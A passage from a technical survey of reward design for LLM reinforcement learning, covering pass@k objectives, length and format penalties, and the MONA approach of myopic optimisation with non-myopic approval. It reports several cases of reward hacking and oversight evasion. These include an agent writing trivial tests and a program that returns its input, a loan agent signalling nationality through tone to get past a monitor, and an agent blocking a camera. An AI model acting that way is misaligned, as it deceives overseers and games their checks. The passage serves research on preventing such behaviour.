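An ordinary outcome reward scores each rollout by itself, so eight copies of one right solution earn as much as eight different ones. Pass@k training instead gives a set of $k$ rollouts a reward of 1 if any of them is right. The expected reward is then pass@k itself, so training weights each problem by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the factor from the argument about overtraining, where $p$ is the success rate. Apart from the leading $k$, this weight is the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, because only then does a right answer add anything. *RSPO* (2025) estimates the weight from a group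 of $n$ rollouts with $c$ right answers:

$$k\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

With eight rollouts and $k = 4$, a single correct rollout has a weight of 4, because the three others grouped with it are always wrong. If seven rollouts are correct, each has a weight of 0, because only one wrong rollout is left to group with it. Ordinary training gives a weight of 1 in both cases. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same kind of weight and notes that it is zero whenever fewer than $k-1$ rollouts are wrong.

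Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, built this reward into a variant of GRPO. They consider every possible set of $k$ rollouts from the group, normalise the rewards of the sets, and give each rollout the average advantage of the sets that contain it. Let $M = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ be the share of sets with a right answer, and $\sigma = \sqrt{M(1-M)}$. The advantages are then

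$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-M}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-M-\frac{\binom{n-c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\right)$$

The table shows the results for eight rollouts and $k=4$. The total is the sum of the advantages' absolute values over the group.

| Right answers | GRPO: right, wrong | GRPO total | Pass@4: right, wrong | Pass@4 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | 5.3 | +1.00, −0.14 | 2.0 |
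| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | 6.9 | +0.52, −0.17 | 2.1 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | 8.0 | +0.12, −0.12 | 1.0 |
| 7 | +0.38, −2.65 | 5.3 | 0, 0 | 0 |

GRPO gives a problem with seven successes the same total weight as a problem with one. Pass@4 training gives the first problem no weight and concentrates on the second. This also limits overtraining on solved problems, which can reduce variety.

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on logic puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k.

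| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7%, 10.1% | 10.9%, 21.6% |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 12.9%, 21.3% | 45.2%, 56.0% |
| Pass@k reward | 17.9%, 29.8% | 44.5%, 57.4% |
| Pass@k reward, then ordinary | 30.8%, 40.6% | 46.8%, 57.9% |

The 7B model gained on both measures, while the 32B model gained 1.4 points in pass@k and lost 0.7 in pass@1. Much of the 7B model's large jump in the last row came from one type of puzzle, code-breaking, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. During pass@k training, the models' wrong answers became more varied and entropy stayed higher. The pass@k reward gives some wrong answers credit when another answer in the same set is correct, so the team tested whether rewarding wrong answers at random would work as well, and found that it made the models worse.

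### Why pass@1 can fall

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) report a clearer counterpart to the 32B result in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model on pass@8 for 500 steps and repeated the run five times. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

On any single problem, both objectives improve when $p$ rises. They conflict because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 6% and lowers it on an easy problem from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls from 47.5% to 47%, but average pass@8 rises from about 67% to 70%, because eight attempts at the easy problem still nearly always include a correct one.

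Barakat and colleagues measured this conflict directly. At the start, the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of +0.03. By the end it was −0.25, so a step towards higher pass@8 tended to lower pass@1. Their model already solved most of its problems, whereas Chen's 7B model began below 5%, so its pass@1 had little room to fall. That difference may explain why only one of the two teams saw a clear drop in pass@1.

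### A bonus for unlikely right answers

Pass@k training changes how much weight each problem gets, but treats all correct answers to a problem alike. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that GRPO in practice reinforces some correct answers more than others. They trained a DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, sampling 32 attempts per theorem. GRPO raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16, but when each model had hundreds of attempts, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the base model. Training had almost never made the least probable correct proofs more likely. The researchers call this rank bias and suspect the optimiser causes it, because nothing in GRPO's formula favours probable answers.

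Their remedy ranks the $G$ rollouts by probability, from 0 for the most probable, and reduces the reward of the more probable correct ones:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

Wrong answers still earn 0. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are right and the wrong one is the least probable. GRPO would give every right answer an advantage of +0.38. With the bonus, the most probable right answer gets +0.04 and the least probable right answer gets +0.70. The method skips groups that are all right or all wrong, so rank alone never causes an update.

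The team also tried a second pass over each batch. The first pass pushes the probable proofs up to PPO's clipping limit, so the second acts on the rare ones. Of 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707 during one epoch, ordinary GRPO 7,860, GRPO with the bonus 8,023, and GRPO with the bonus and a second pass 8,065. On held-out theorems, the bonus clearly improved pass@k at large $k$ and slightly lowered it at $k = 1$ and 2. These runs also had a stronger KL penalty, but the penalty alone only stopped the decline.

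In a larger run, the full method reached 84.3% at pass@32 and 88.8% at pass@128 on the held-out theorems. DeepSeek's version of the model, trained with GRPO on other data, reached 84.8% and 87.5%, so any advantage over a well-tuned GRPO run is small. The bonus is unusually safe with Lean because Lean checks the whole proof. If a checker tests only the final number, an improbable right answer is more likely to be a lucky guess, and the bonus would reinforce it.

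ProGRPO, the method in Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026), *Back to Basics*, uses the model's confidence instead of a rank:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\big(c(x) - c(y_i \mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the typical probability of the least certain fifth of the tokens in the prompt $x$ or the response $y_i$. A response that the model generates with low confidence gains advantage relative to one that it generates with high confidence. The formula applies to wrong responses too, so training discourages low-confidence errors less than high-confidence ones.

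*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards rollouts that differ from the rest of their group. It measures how varied the group is with and without each rollout, and the difference is that rollout's bonus. If seven rollouts are near-copies of each other and one is different, removing a copy changes little, so most of the bonus goes to the different one. The paper reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k.

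### Matching a distribution

Other methods replace the maximum with a target. *GFlowRL* (2026) describes the general form, in which the model should write each response with a probability that depends on its reward:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

In this formula a larger $\beta$ favours reward more strongly, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. All right responses have the same target probability. A model that always writes one of them would earn full reward but miss the target. FlowRL, an earlier method of this kind, builds on an objective called trajectory balance, which in its basic form minimises

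$$\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta R(x,y)\big)^2$$

If one right response is much more probable than another, this expression cannot be zero for both, so training pulls their probabilities together.

Li, Goncharova and colleagues compared FlowRL and ProGRPO with ordinary GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@32.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
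|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6%, 57.1% | 23.2%, 62.9% |
| GRPO | 37.6%, 54.7% | 47.9%, 63.1% |
| FlowRL | 35.3%, 61.0% | – |
| ProGRPO | 43.3%, 68.5% | 52.7%, 72.2% |

GRPO lowered the 7B model's pass@32, as in the sharpening studies. FlowRL raised pass@32 but had a lower pass@1 than GRPO, while ProGRPO improved both metrics. ProGRPO's lead is too broad to come from one benchmark, though the largest gaps are on the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each.

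Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL still measures distance from the target in the wrong direction. Suppose the target is half style A and half style B, and the model writes A 99% of the time. Reward maximisation with an entropy bonus minimises the divergence from model to target, which is 0.64 here and never exceeds 0.69, even if B disappears. The divergence from target to model is 1.61 and grows without limit as B disappears. Both are zero when the model matches the even split, so the choice between them matters only for a model that has not reached the target.

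Their method, DMPO, compares the target and the model within each group of rollouts, because nobody can sample from the full target. It adds a penalty to the GRPO loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(p_i - q_i)^2, \qquad p_i \propto e^{R_i/\alpha}, \quad q_i \propto e^{\ell_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average log-probability per token of response $i$. Neither choice fits the argument well. A squared error has a limit, so losing a style no longer carries an unbounded cost. Averaging over tokens also hides most of a collapse. Two responses of 1,000 tokens with averages of −0.1 and −0.5 have $q$ values in a ratio of 1.5 to 1, while the true ratio of their probabilities is $e^{400}$.

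DMPO still helped on hard optimisation problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are good. It reached 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO, and gained 2.0% on mathematics. In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) build the target from advantages instead of rewards, and report better accuracy and more varied outputs without using more training resources than GRPO.

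*PowerFlow* (2026) trains a model toward the base model's own distribution raised to a power $\alpha$. A power above 1 keeps responses in the same order of probability but widens the gaps between them, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 at $\alpha = 2$. A language model judged the variety of strategies in 16 samples per AIME problem and gave PowerFlow 4.05 and GRPO 3.93, a small difference.

None of these targets includes output styles. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) let developers choose the categories and their shares, such as half Python and half prose, and reward the model for matching them. They also find that GRPO concentrates on one category, and that entropy bonuses and higher sampling temperatures can only spread outputs towards uniformity. Of all these methods, theirs acts most directly on the takeover described in *Echo Chamber*, but developers have to know in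 advance which categories are worth keeping.

### Rewards for length

The simplest reward on form subtracts a charge for length, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $L$ the limit:

$$r = R - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{L}$$

Developers use a length penalty to get the same answers in fewer tokens. But when every rollout in a group fails, the rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that comes from the penalty alone, so the penalty's weight $\lambda$ cancels, as the weight of the small bonus did in Wang's household tasks. If half of the failures have 500 tokens and half have 1,500, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1 for any $\lambda$. The model therefore learns to end its attempts early on the hardest problems.

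Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, charge only for answers close to the limit. With a buffer of $B$ tokens below the limit, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L-B \\ \dfrac{(L-B)-|y|}{B} & L-B < |y| \le L \\ -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

DAPO sets the length limit $L$ to 20,480 tokens and the penalty range $B$ to 4,096, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Before this change, an answer that ran over the limit counted as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound up to the cut. The sliding penalty begins before the limit and doesn't affect answers below 16,384 tokens. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so even a right answer at the limit scores higher than any wrong one. Adding the penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. DAPO's full method also drops groups that are all right or all wrong, which removes the incentive to give up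 early.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted short answers when the model is right and longer attempts when it is wrong. Their cosine reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an empty response to $r_L$ at the limit:

$$r(|y|) = r_L + \tfrac12\,(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi |y|}{L}\right)$$

Right and wrong answers have separate values of $r_0$ and $r_L$, and an answer that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty. Suppose that as length increases, the reward falls from 2 to 1 for right answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A wrong answer earns −8.5 at a quarter of the limit and −1.5 at three quarters. Lengthening it from one to the other gains 7 points, and replacing the longer wrong answer with a short right one gains about 3 more.

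The reward stabilised the length of responses, but with enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats length bias as one case of a general conflict between a proxy reward and the quality of reasoning.

### Rewards for format and against repetition

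To stop the repetition, Yeo and colleagues charged for every token in a repeated word sequence. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$r_{\text{rep}} = -\lambda \times (\text{number of tokens in repeated sequences})$$

This reduced the copying and improved accuracy. A counting rule catches only the repetition it can measure, though, as the PURE experiments showed.

Format rewards add a fixed amount $w$ when a response has the required layout, such as a marked final answer:

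$$r = R + w \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct format}]$$

Format rewards are meant to make answers readable for the checker. According to Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026), when a model starts with almost no right answers, its format score climbs while accuracy stays flat, because format is the only part of the reward it can reliably get. The damage is usually limited, because the format reward stops affecting the advantages once every response has the right format.

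### Partial credit that lowered accuracy

Verma's clearest failure came from a search agent with five reward terms:

$$r = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

$F_1$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer, and the other terms penalize tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands. Together, these terms were meant to teach the agent to search carefully and answer from what it found.

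At training step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent ran roughly one search per question. It had learned to give answers that its sources appeared to support, whether or not those answers were right. Around step 1,302, its responses grew too long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

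The sum allows this exchange because each term adds to the reward regardless of the others. Suppose grounding has a weight of 0.3 and rises from 50% to 88%. That adds 0.11 to the reward, more than the 0.07 that the agent would lose if its $F_1$ fell as far as exact match did. A small enough weight would make this exchange lower the total reward, so Verma's argument that adjusting the weights would only move the problem is too strong as a general rule. It does hold for groups in which every answer is wrong, because there GRPO's normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies all the extra terms.

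Verma's solution multiplies the extra terms by a gate that depends on correctness, with $\sigma$ squeezing its input into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times(\text{extra terms})$$

The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an $F_1$ of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. The evidence comes from one agent, but the explanation fits the success of partial credit for verified programs. There, each point was given for a proof that full success also required, whereas an agent can ground an answer well without getting any closer to the right one.

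### When every rollout fails

The gate also removes all credit from groups with no correct answer, and most reshaped rewards have the same limitation. Pass@k training multiplies its weight by a reward of zero. The bonus for unlikely answers applies only to correct ones, and ProGRPO reverts to GRPO's advantages, which are all zero. DMPO still produces an update, but when all rewards are equal, its target is an even split among the sampled failures, regardless of which came closest.

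*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in a common training set when given 32 attempts at each. The paper then tests several ways of encouraging exploration on problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of these problems. An entropy bonus did no better and made the model's outputs increasingly random. Pass@k training did worse than the ordinary reward, and larger values of $k$ made it worse still. Pass@k training reduces the gap in reward between right and wrong rollouts, which weakens the signal from the rare successes.

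One reply is that a model can learn hard problems by practising on easier ones, as it did in the rewriting game. When Qu and colleagues mixed easy problems into the training set, the model improved faster at first but levelled off below a model trained only on the hard problems. In a test with two problems, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one considerably slowed learning of the hard problem. Practice seems to transfer when problems share rules, which varied competition problems often do not. Another reply is to penalise every failure, as in the work on overtraining, but this only steers the model away from the wrong answers it has sampled.

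Qu and colleagues instead keep the outcome reward and change where rollouts begin. Their method, POPE, shows the model the shortest opening of a human-written solution from which it succeeds at least once, and asks it to continue. Training mixes these prompts equally with the original problems, and the model is never trained to imitate the human text. With POPE, the model solved about 10% more of the hard training problems without help. Pass@1 on a competition benchmark rose from 48% before training to 58%, and pass@16 rose from 77% to 83%.

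It is less obvious why practice with an opening should help the model solve problems without one. Qu and colleagues think the model often goes back over the given steps, and so learns to succeed from points it can also reach alone. To test this, they told the model not to restate or revisit the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it. POPE doesn't score steps, but it still needs someone to have written correct ones, so it cannot help with problems that have no known solution.

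## The safety case for rewarding approved steps

Most work on step rewards aims to produce more correct answers, but some AI safety researchers want to score steps because training on results can reinforce methods that nobody understands or wants. They would reward each step according to how good an overseer judges it to be, regardless of what it leads to later.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought (2022), makes this argument. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed. A system trained on results gives people no such grounds for trust, because training adjusts all its parts together until the final score is high. In MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, one network looks like a model of how the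 game unfolds, but it doesn't have to represent the game in a way people can understand.

Stuhlmüller and Byun worry mainly that every measure of results is imperfect. If a capable enough system can raise its score more easily by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the task, it will eventually do so. Some results also arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. They therefore propose dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge. A business adviser trained on results would learn to make the decisions that turned out to be profitable, while one trained on process would learn to make those that a well-informed supervisor found sensible beforehand. They concede that training on results can almost always improve any single metric, so developers will be under strong pressure to use it.

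### What MONA leaves out

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a reinforcement learning method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, which can be a person or a program, scores each action by how useful it expects the action to be for the rest of the task. Training then treats every step as if it were the last. A step here is everything the model writes before it receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it can be as long as a complete set of unit tests.

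Leaving out discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ to maximise

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the task's immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The missing term is the expected sum of later rewards. Approval takes its place as the source of foresight. To train a neural network this way, the team cuts each rollout into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual policy gradient on the pieces.

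Unlike potential-based shaping, this cut changes which policy is best. The trained model can miss a strategy that would suit it better, as in the earlier example of the helper model that was better at algebra. This kind of loss is a deliberate tradeoff in MONA, because the same cut keeps a model from learning plans that lead to reward in ways the overseer did not foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of incentives. An ordinary agent's action affects every later state and reward, and its objective counts all those rewards, so it has an incentive to control them. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the current step's rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing a trick for later.

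### An example with tests that are too easy

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The agent's reward is the share of these tests that the program passes. The overseer finds thorough tests more useful than trivial ones but does not realise that the agent can raise its reward by writing trivial ones.

| Tests | Approval of the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
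|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Trivial | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent writes trivial and thorough tests equally often, the average credit under ordinary training is 1.45. Trivial tests get an advantage of +0.05 and thorough ones −0.05, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA the average is 0.65, so trivial tests get −0.15 and thorough ones +0.15. The undeserved reward of 1.0 still reinforces the program that received it, but not the tests that made it possible.

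The overseer only has to rate the trivial tests lower, and can do so without detecting the cheating. If it gave both kinds 0.8, MONA would reinforce neither over the other, and the result would depend on the model's existing habits. If it preferred the trivial tests, MONA would reinforce them. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this weakness with Filan (2025) in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. He expects preparations for a trick to look odd to an overseer, who would then rate them below ordinary work.

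### The experiments

The team built three environments in which ordinary training would lead to cheating over several steps. In each comparison, ordinary training and MONA received the same rewards, but only MONA stopped later rewards from affecting how earlier steps were trained.

One environment closely matched the example above. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Lindner thinks the grader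 probably favoured thorough tests slightly, and the team did not try rewarding correctness alone.

In the loan environment, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team had generated the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned +1 if it matched the rewarded one and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

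MONA reached about that level, and ordinary training exceeded it without triggering the monitor. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. In one experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the agent still hid it, so the penalty did not cause the hiding. The team suspects the model already tended to avoid the subject.

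The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect rewards for pushing in two. MONA agents pushed in a single box, while agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera. MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it did more than steer exploration away from that strategy.

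These results are good evidence that whether earlier steps get credit for later rewards can determine which strategy training reinforces, even when the scores stay the same. They are weaker evidence about realistic tasks, because the language tasks had only two steps and the approval in the grid came from a policy that already behaved as intended. The team also tried an auction game between two agents, expecting ordinary training to make them collude. The agents explored collusion but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the game could not show whether MONA helps.

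In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent cheated in 0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast but do not come from new training runs.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance of intended behaviour, another estimated the chance of cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's longest runs had 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. An agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat, so this is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

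### Approval and later success

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Many step scores, such as Monte Carlo step labels, estimate later success, so they reward each step for its expected effect on the outcome. In the example with tests, such a score would be about 1.0 for trivial tests and 0.6 for thorough ones. Training on it would reinforce trivial tests even if no later reward were credited to the step of writing them. If the score is the model's own expected future reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

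Using a different model to finish the task does not remove the problem. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

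The approvals in Camera Dropbox were also forecasts of success, but they did not bring the cheating back. They came from a policy that pushed in one box, under a corrected reward that penalised pushing in a second, so the forecasts never included the undeserved reward. In practice, a developer who could write down the corrected reward would have less need for MONA.

Rewarding steps on their judged merit is not enough by itself either, because the ordinary agents in the language tasks received the same judgements as the MONA agents and still cheated. According to Lindner, some researchers once used "process supervision" to mean much the same as MONA, but the term now usually describes step rewards that training still adds together. Human-labelled PRMs are usually used this way in reinforcement learning, so a step can still gain credit from the scores of later steps.

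Success-based scores are also common in training for AI agents. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) lists four recent methods of process supervision, which draw on sampled completions, estimates of progress towards the goal, outcome labels or preferences between whole attempts. Scoring steps by success is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a reliable checker, since developers mostly want the right answer. How steps are scored matters more when an agent can earn the final reward without deserving it.

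A very good forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. Overseers who imagine the future themselves can make a similar mistake if they foresee a good-looking result but not the bad means of reaching it. Lindner accepts that this can happen but considers it unlikely when people try to picture how a plan would unfold.

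### What the protection costs

A MONA agent learns only long-term plans whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful. For example, Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but later proved brilliant.

An agent can still surpass its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. The paper proves that if the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Real approval will be less exact. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements to see how far it could surpass that player, which would directly measure how much performance is lost by relying on human approval.

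Steven Byrnes expects a much greater burden. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on an earlier form of the proposal, he imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and wants to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor might find the question sensible. But the AI is not rewarded for the project's success, so the auditor must also be able to tell this question apart from thousands of similar ones that would not help. To do that, the auditor could have to redo much of the project. The objection is strongest for long projects in which each step depends on knowledge the AI has built up along the way. It is weaker where an overseer can judge a step from a short summary.

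Overseers can also be wrong about a single step, and MONA then reinforces their mistake. In the programming environment, agents sometimes wrote a separate line of code for each test, which returned the output that test expected. The team discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge checked whether each sentence of a model's reasoning was faithful to a source text. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added no information. More generally, rewarding the content of a reasoning trace can make the trace a worse guide to what the model does.

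Shorter steps give the model less room for such tricks but make training more dependent on the overseer's foresight. MONA can also optimize a few steps ahead and rely on approval beyond that. In Camera Dropbox, a moderately longer horizon made up for noisy approval without causing cheating, but too long a horizon brought the cheating back. Developers would not know in advance at what length cheating would return. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or prepare one that people could not undo.

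Removing an incentive does not guarantee that a model will lack the behaviour. Byrnes accepts that this kind of training would not reinforce seizing power for the sake of later rewards. But he argues that an AI might still acquire long-term goals, because caring about the future would often help it propose steps that auditors like. Training would then strengthen those goals until the AI could act on them against its overseers' wishes. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA would not stop a model from pursuing aims it had acquired in some other way. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could not do enough harm to justify the loss in performance.

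## Do step rewards keep outputs more varied?

MONA probably makes a model's outputs less varied, since the model learns only plans that its overseer recognises as useful. Researchers disagree about the effect of other step rewards, and each view implies different results for entropy, pass@k and the mix of output styles.

| View | Entropy | Pass@k at large k | Mix of styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards only speed up training | Same at equal accuracy | Same at equal accuracy | Same in the end, but reached sooner |
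| Step rewards reach new answers | No clear prediction | Higher, mainly on problems the model almost never solves | New strategies may join the old ones |
| Models game learned scorers | Could go either way | Lower | Shifts to whatever the scorer overrates |
| Step rewards work when tied to the outcome | Higher, if step scores still give a signal when outcomes don't | Slightly higher | The scorer's preferences decide between right answers |
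| The outcome reward needs reshaping | Can stay high without step scores | Higher, if the reward favours rare right answers | Stays mixed only if the reward values variety |

The first row leaves out the effect of chance. Suppose two styles are each right half the time. With an outcome reward and the correct baseline, the tokens that choose the style get an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on how the rest of the response turns out. The odds between the styles stay the same on average, but they drift randomly during training. If each rollout moves the log-odds by 0.05 in a random direction, after 1,600 rollouts they will typically be 0.05 × √1600 = 2 away from where they started, which turns an even split into about 88 to 12. Exact step credit removes this source of drift because it gives the choice of style an advantage of zero. Better credit could therefore preserve variety between equally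 good styles, even though it speeds up the loss of a slightly worse one.

### An agent that analyses data

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly compares entropy under the two kinds of reward. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as an agent that writes and runs code to answer questions about data files, and tested it on the benchmarks DABench and TableBench.

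Their scorer, DataPRM, is a 4B model that can run code of its own to check a step. It gives a correct step 1 and a fatal error 0. An error that the agent can correct from the resulting feedback, such as a wrong column name, gets 0.5. For an attempt with $T$ steps and step scores $u_k$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.5\,R + 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}u_k$$

If the last step's score disagrees with the outcome $R$, the outcome replaces it.

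After 200 training steps, entropy had fallen to about 0.12 with the outcome reward alone, and the reward had stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed at about 0.18 and the reward kept rising, although that reward includes the step scores. Pass@3 rose only in the run with step scores, which also produced the more accurate model, with 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench. The paper does not give the number of runs, so each curve may come from a single run.

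Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer-grained rewards lead to more thorough exploration, but their comparison provides no evidence about credit for single steps. Their method averages the step scores into one number and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the comparison tests a more detailed score for whole attempts. *Save the Good Prefix* describes an earlier method with the same kind of reward.

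Another explanation is the small group size. With four attempts per problem, an agent that solves a problem 80% of the time gets all four right 41% of the time, and the outcome reward then provides no signal, but the combined reward still does. Suppose all four attempts are right, but two of them include one correctable error in five steps. Those two have an average step score of 0.9, so they get a combined reward of 0.95 while the other two get 1. GRPO's normalisation turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1, which pushes the agent away from trial and error on problems it already solves. When all four attempts fail, the step scores rank the failures, which may push the agent away from its usual mistakes. The first effect should narrow the agent's behaviour and the second may widen it, so measuring entropy alone cannot separate them.

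### A KL penalty that acts on every token

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which Yao, Wang and colleagues first posted as *Process Reward Learning*, derives a signal for each token from the KL penalty. An early token affects which text comes later, and so affects how far the later text departs from the base model. GRPO's usual penalty ignores this and charges each token only for its own change in probability. The paper's method, FRPO, charges each token for the rest of the response as well:

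$$A_{i,t} = A_i - \beta\sum_{j=t}^{T_i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j}\mid s_{i,j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{i,j}\mid s_{i,j})}$$

Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage. The log ratios resemble PRIME's token rewards, but they have the opposite sign and use the model being trained instead of a scorer.

Suppose two of five rollouts are right, so each of those two has an advantage of +1.22. In one of them, the log ratios add up to 50. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.01, its first token gets 1.22 − 0.5 = 0.72, while a token near the end gets almost the full 1.22. If the other right rollout is no more probable than it was under the base model, its first token gets the full 1.22. Training therefore reinforces a right answer less if it has already become more probable than it was under the base model.

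The team trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics. The table gives plain averages over six benchmarks, with average accuracy first and pass@16 second.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7%, 36.2% | 21.5%, 47.5% | 27.6%, 55.6% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 30.6%, 49.5% | 42.5%, 59.1% | 49.9%, 64.6% |
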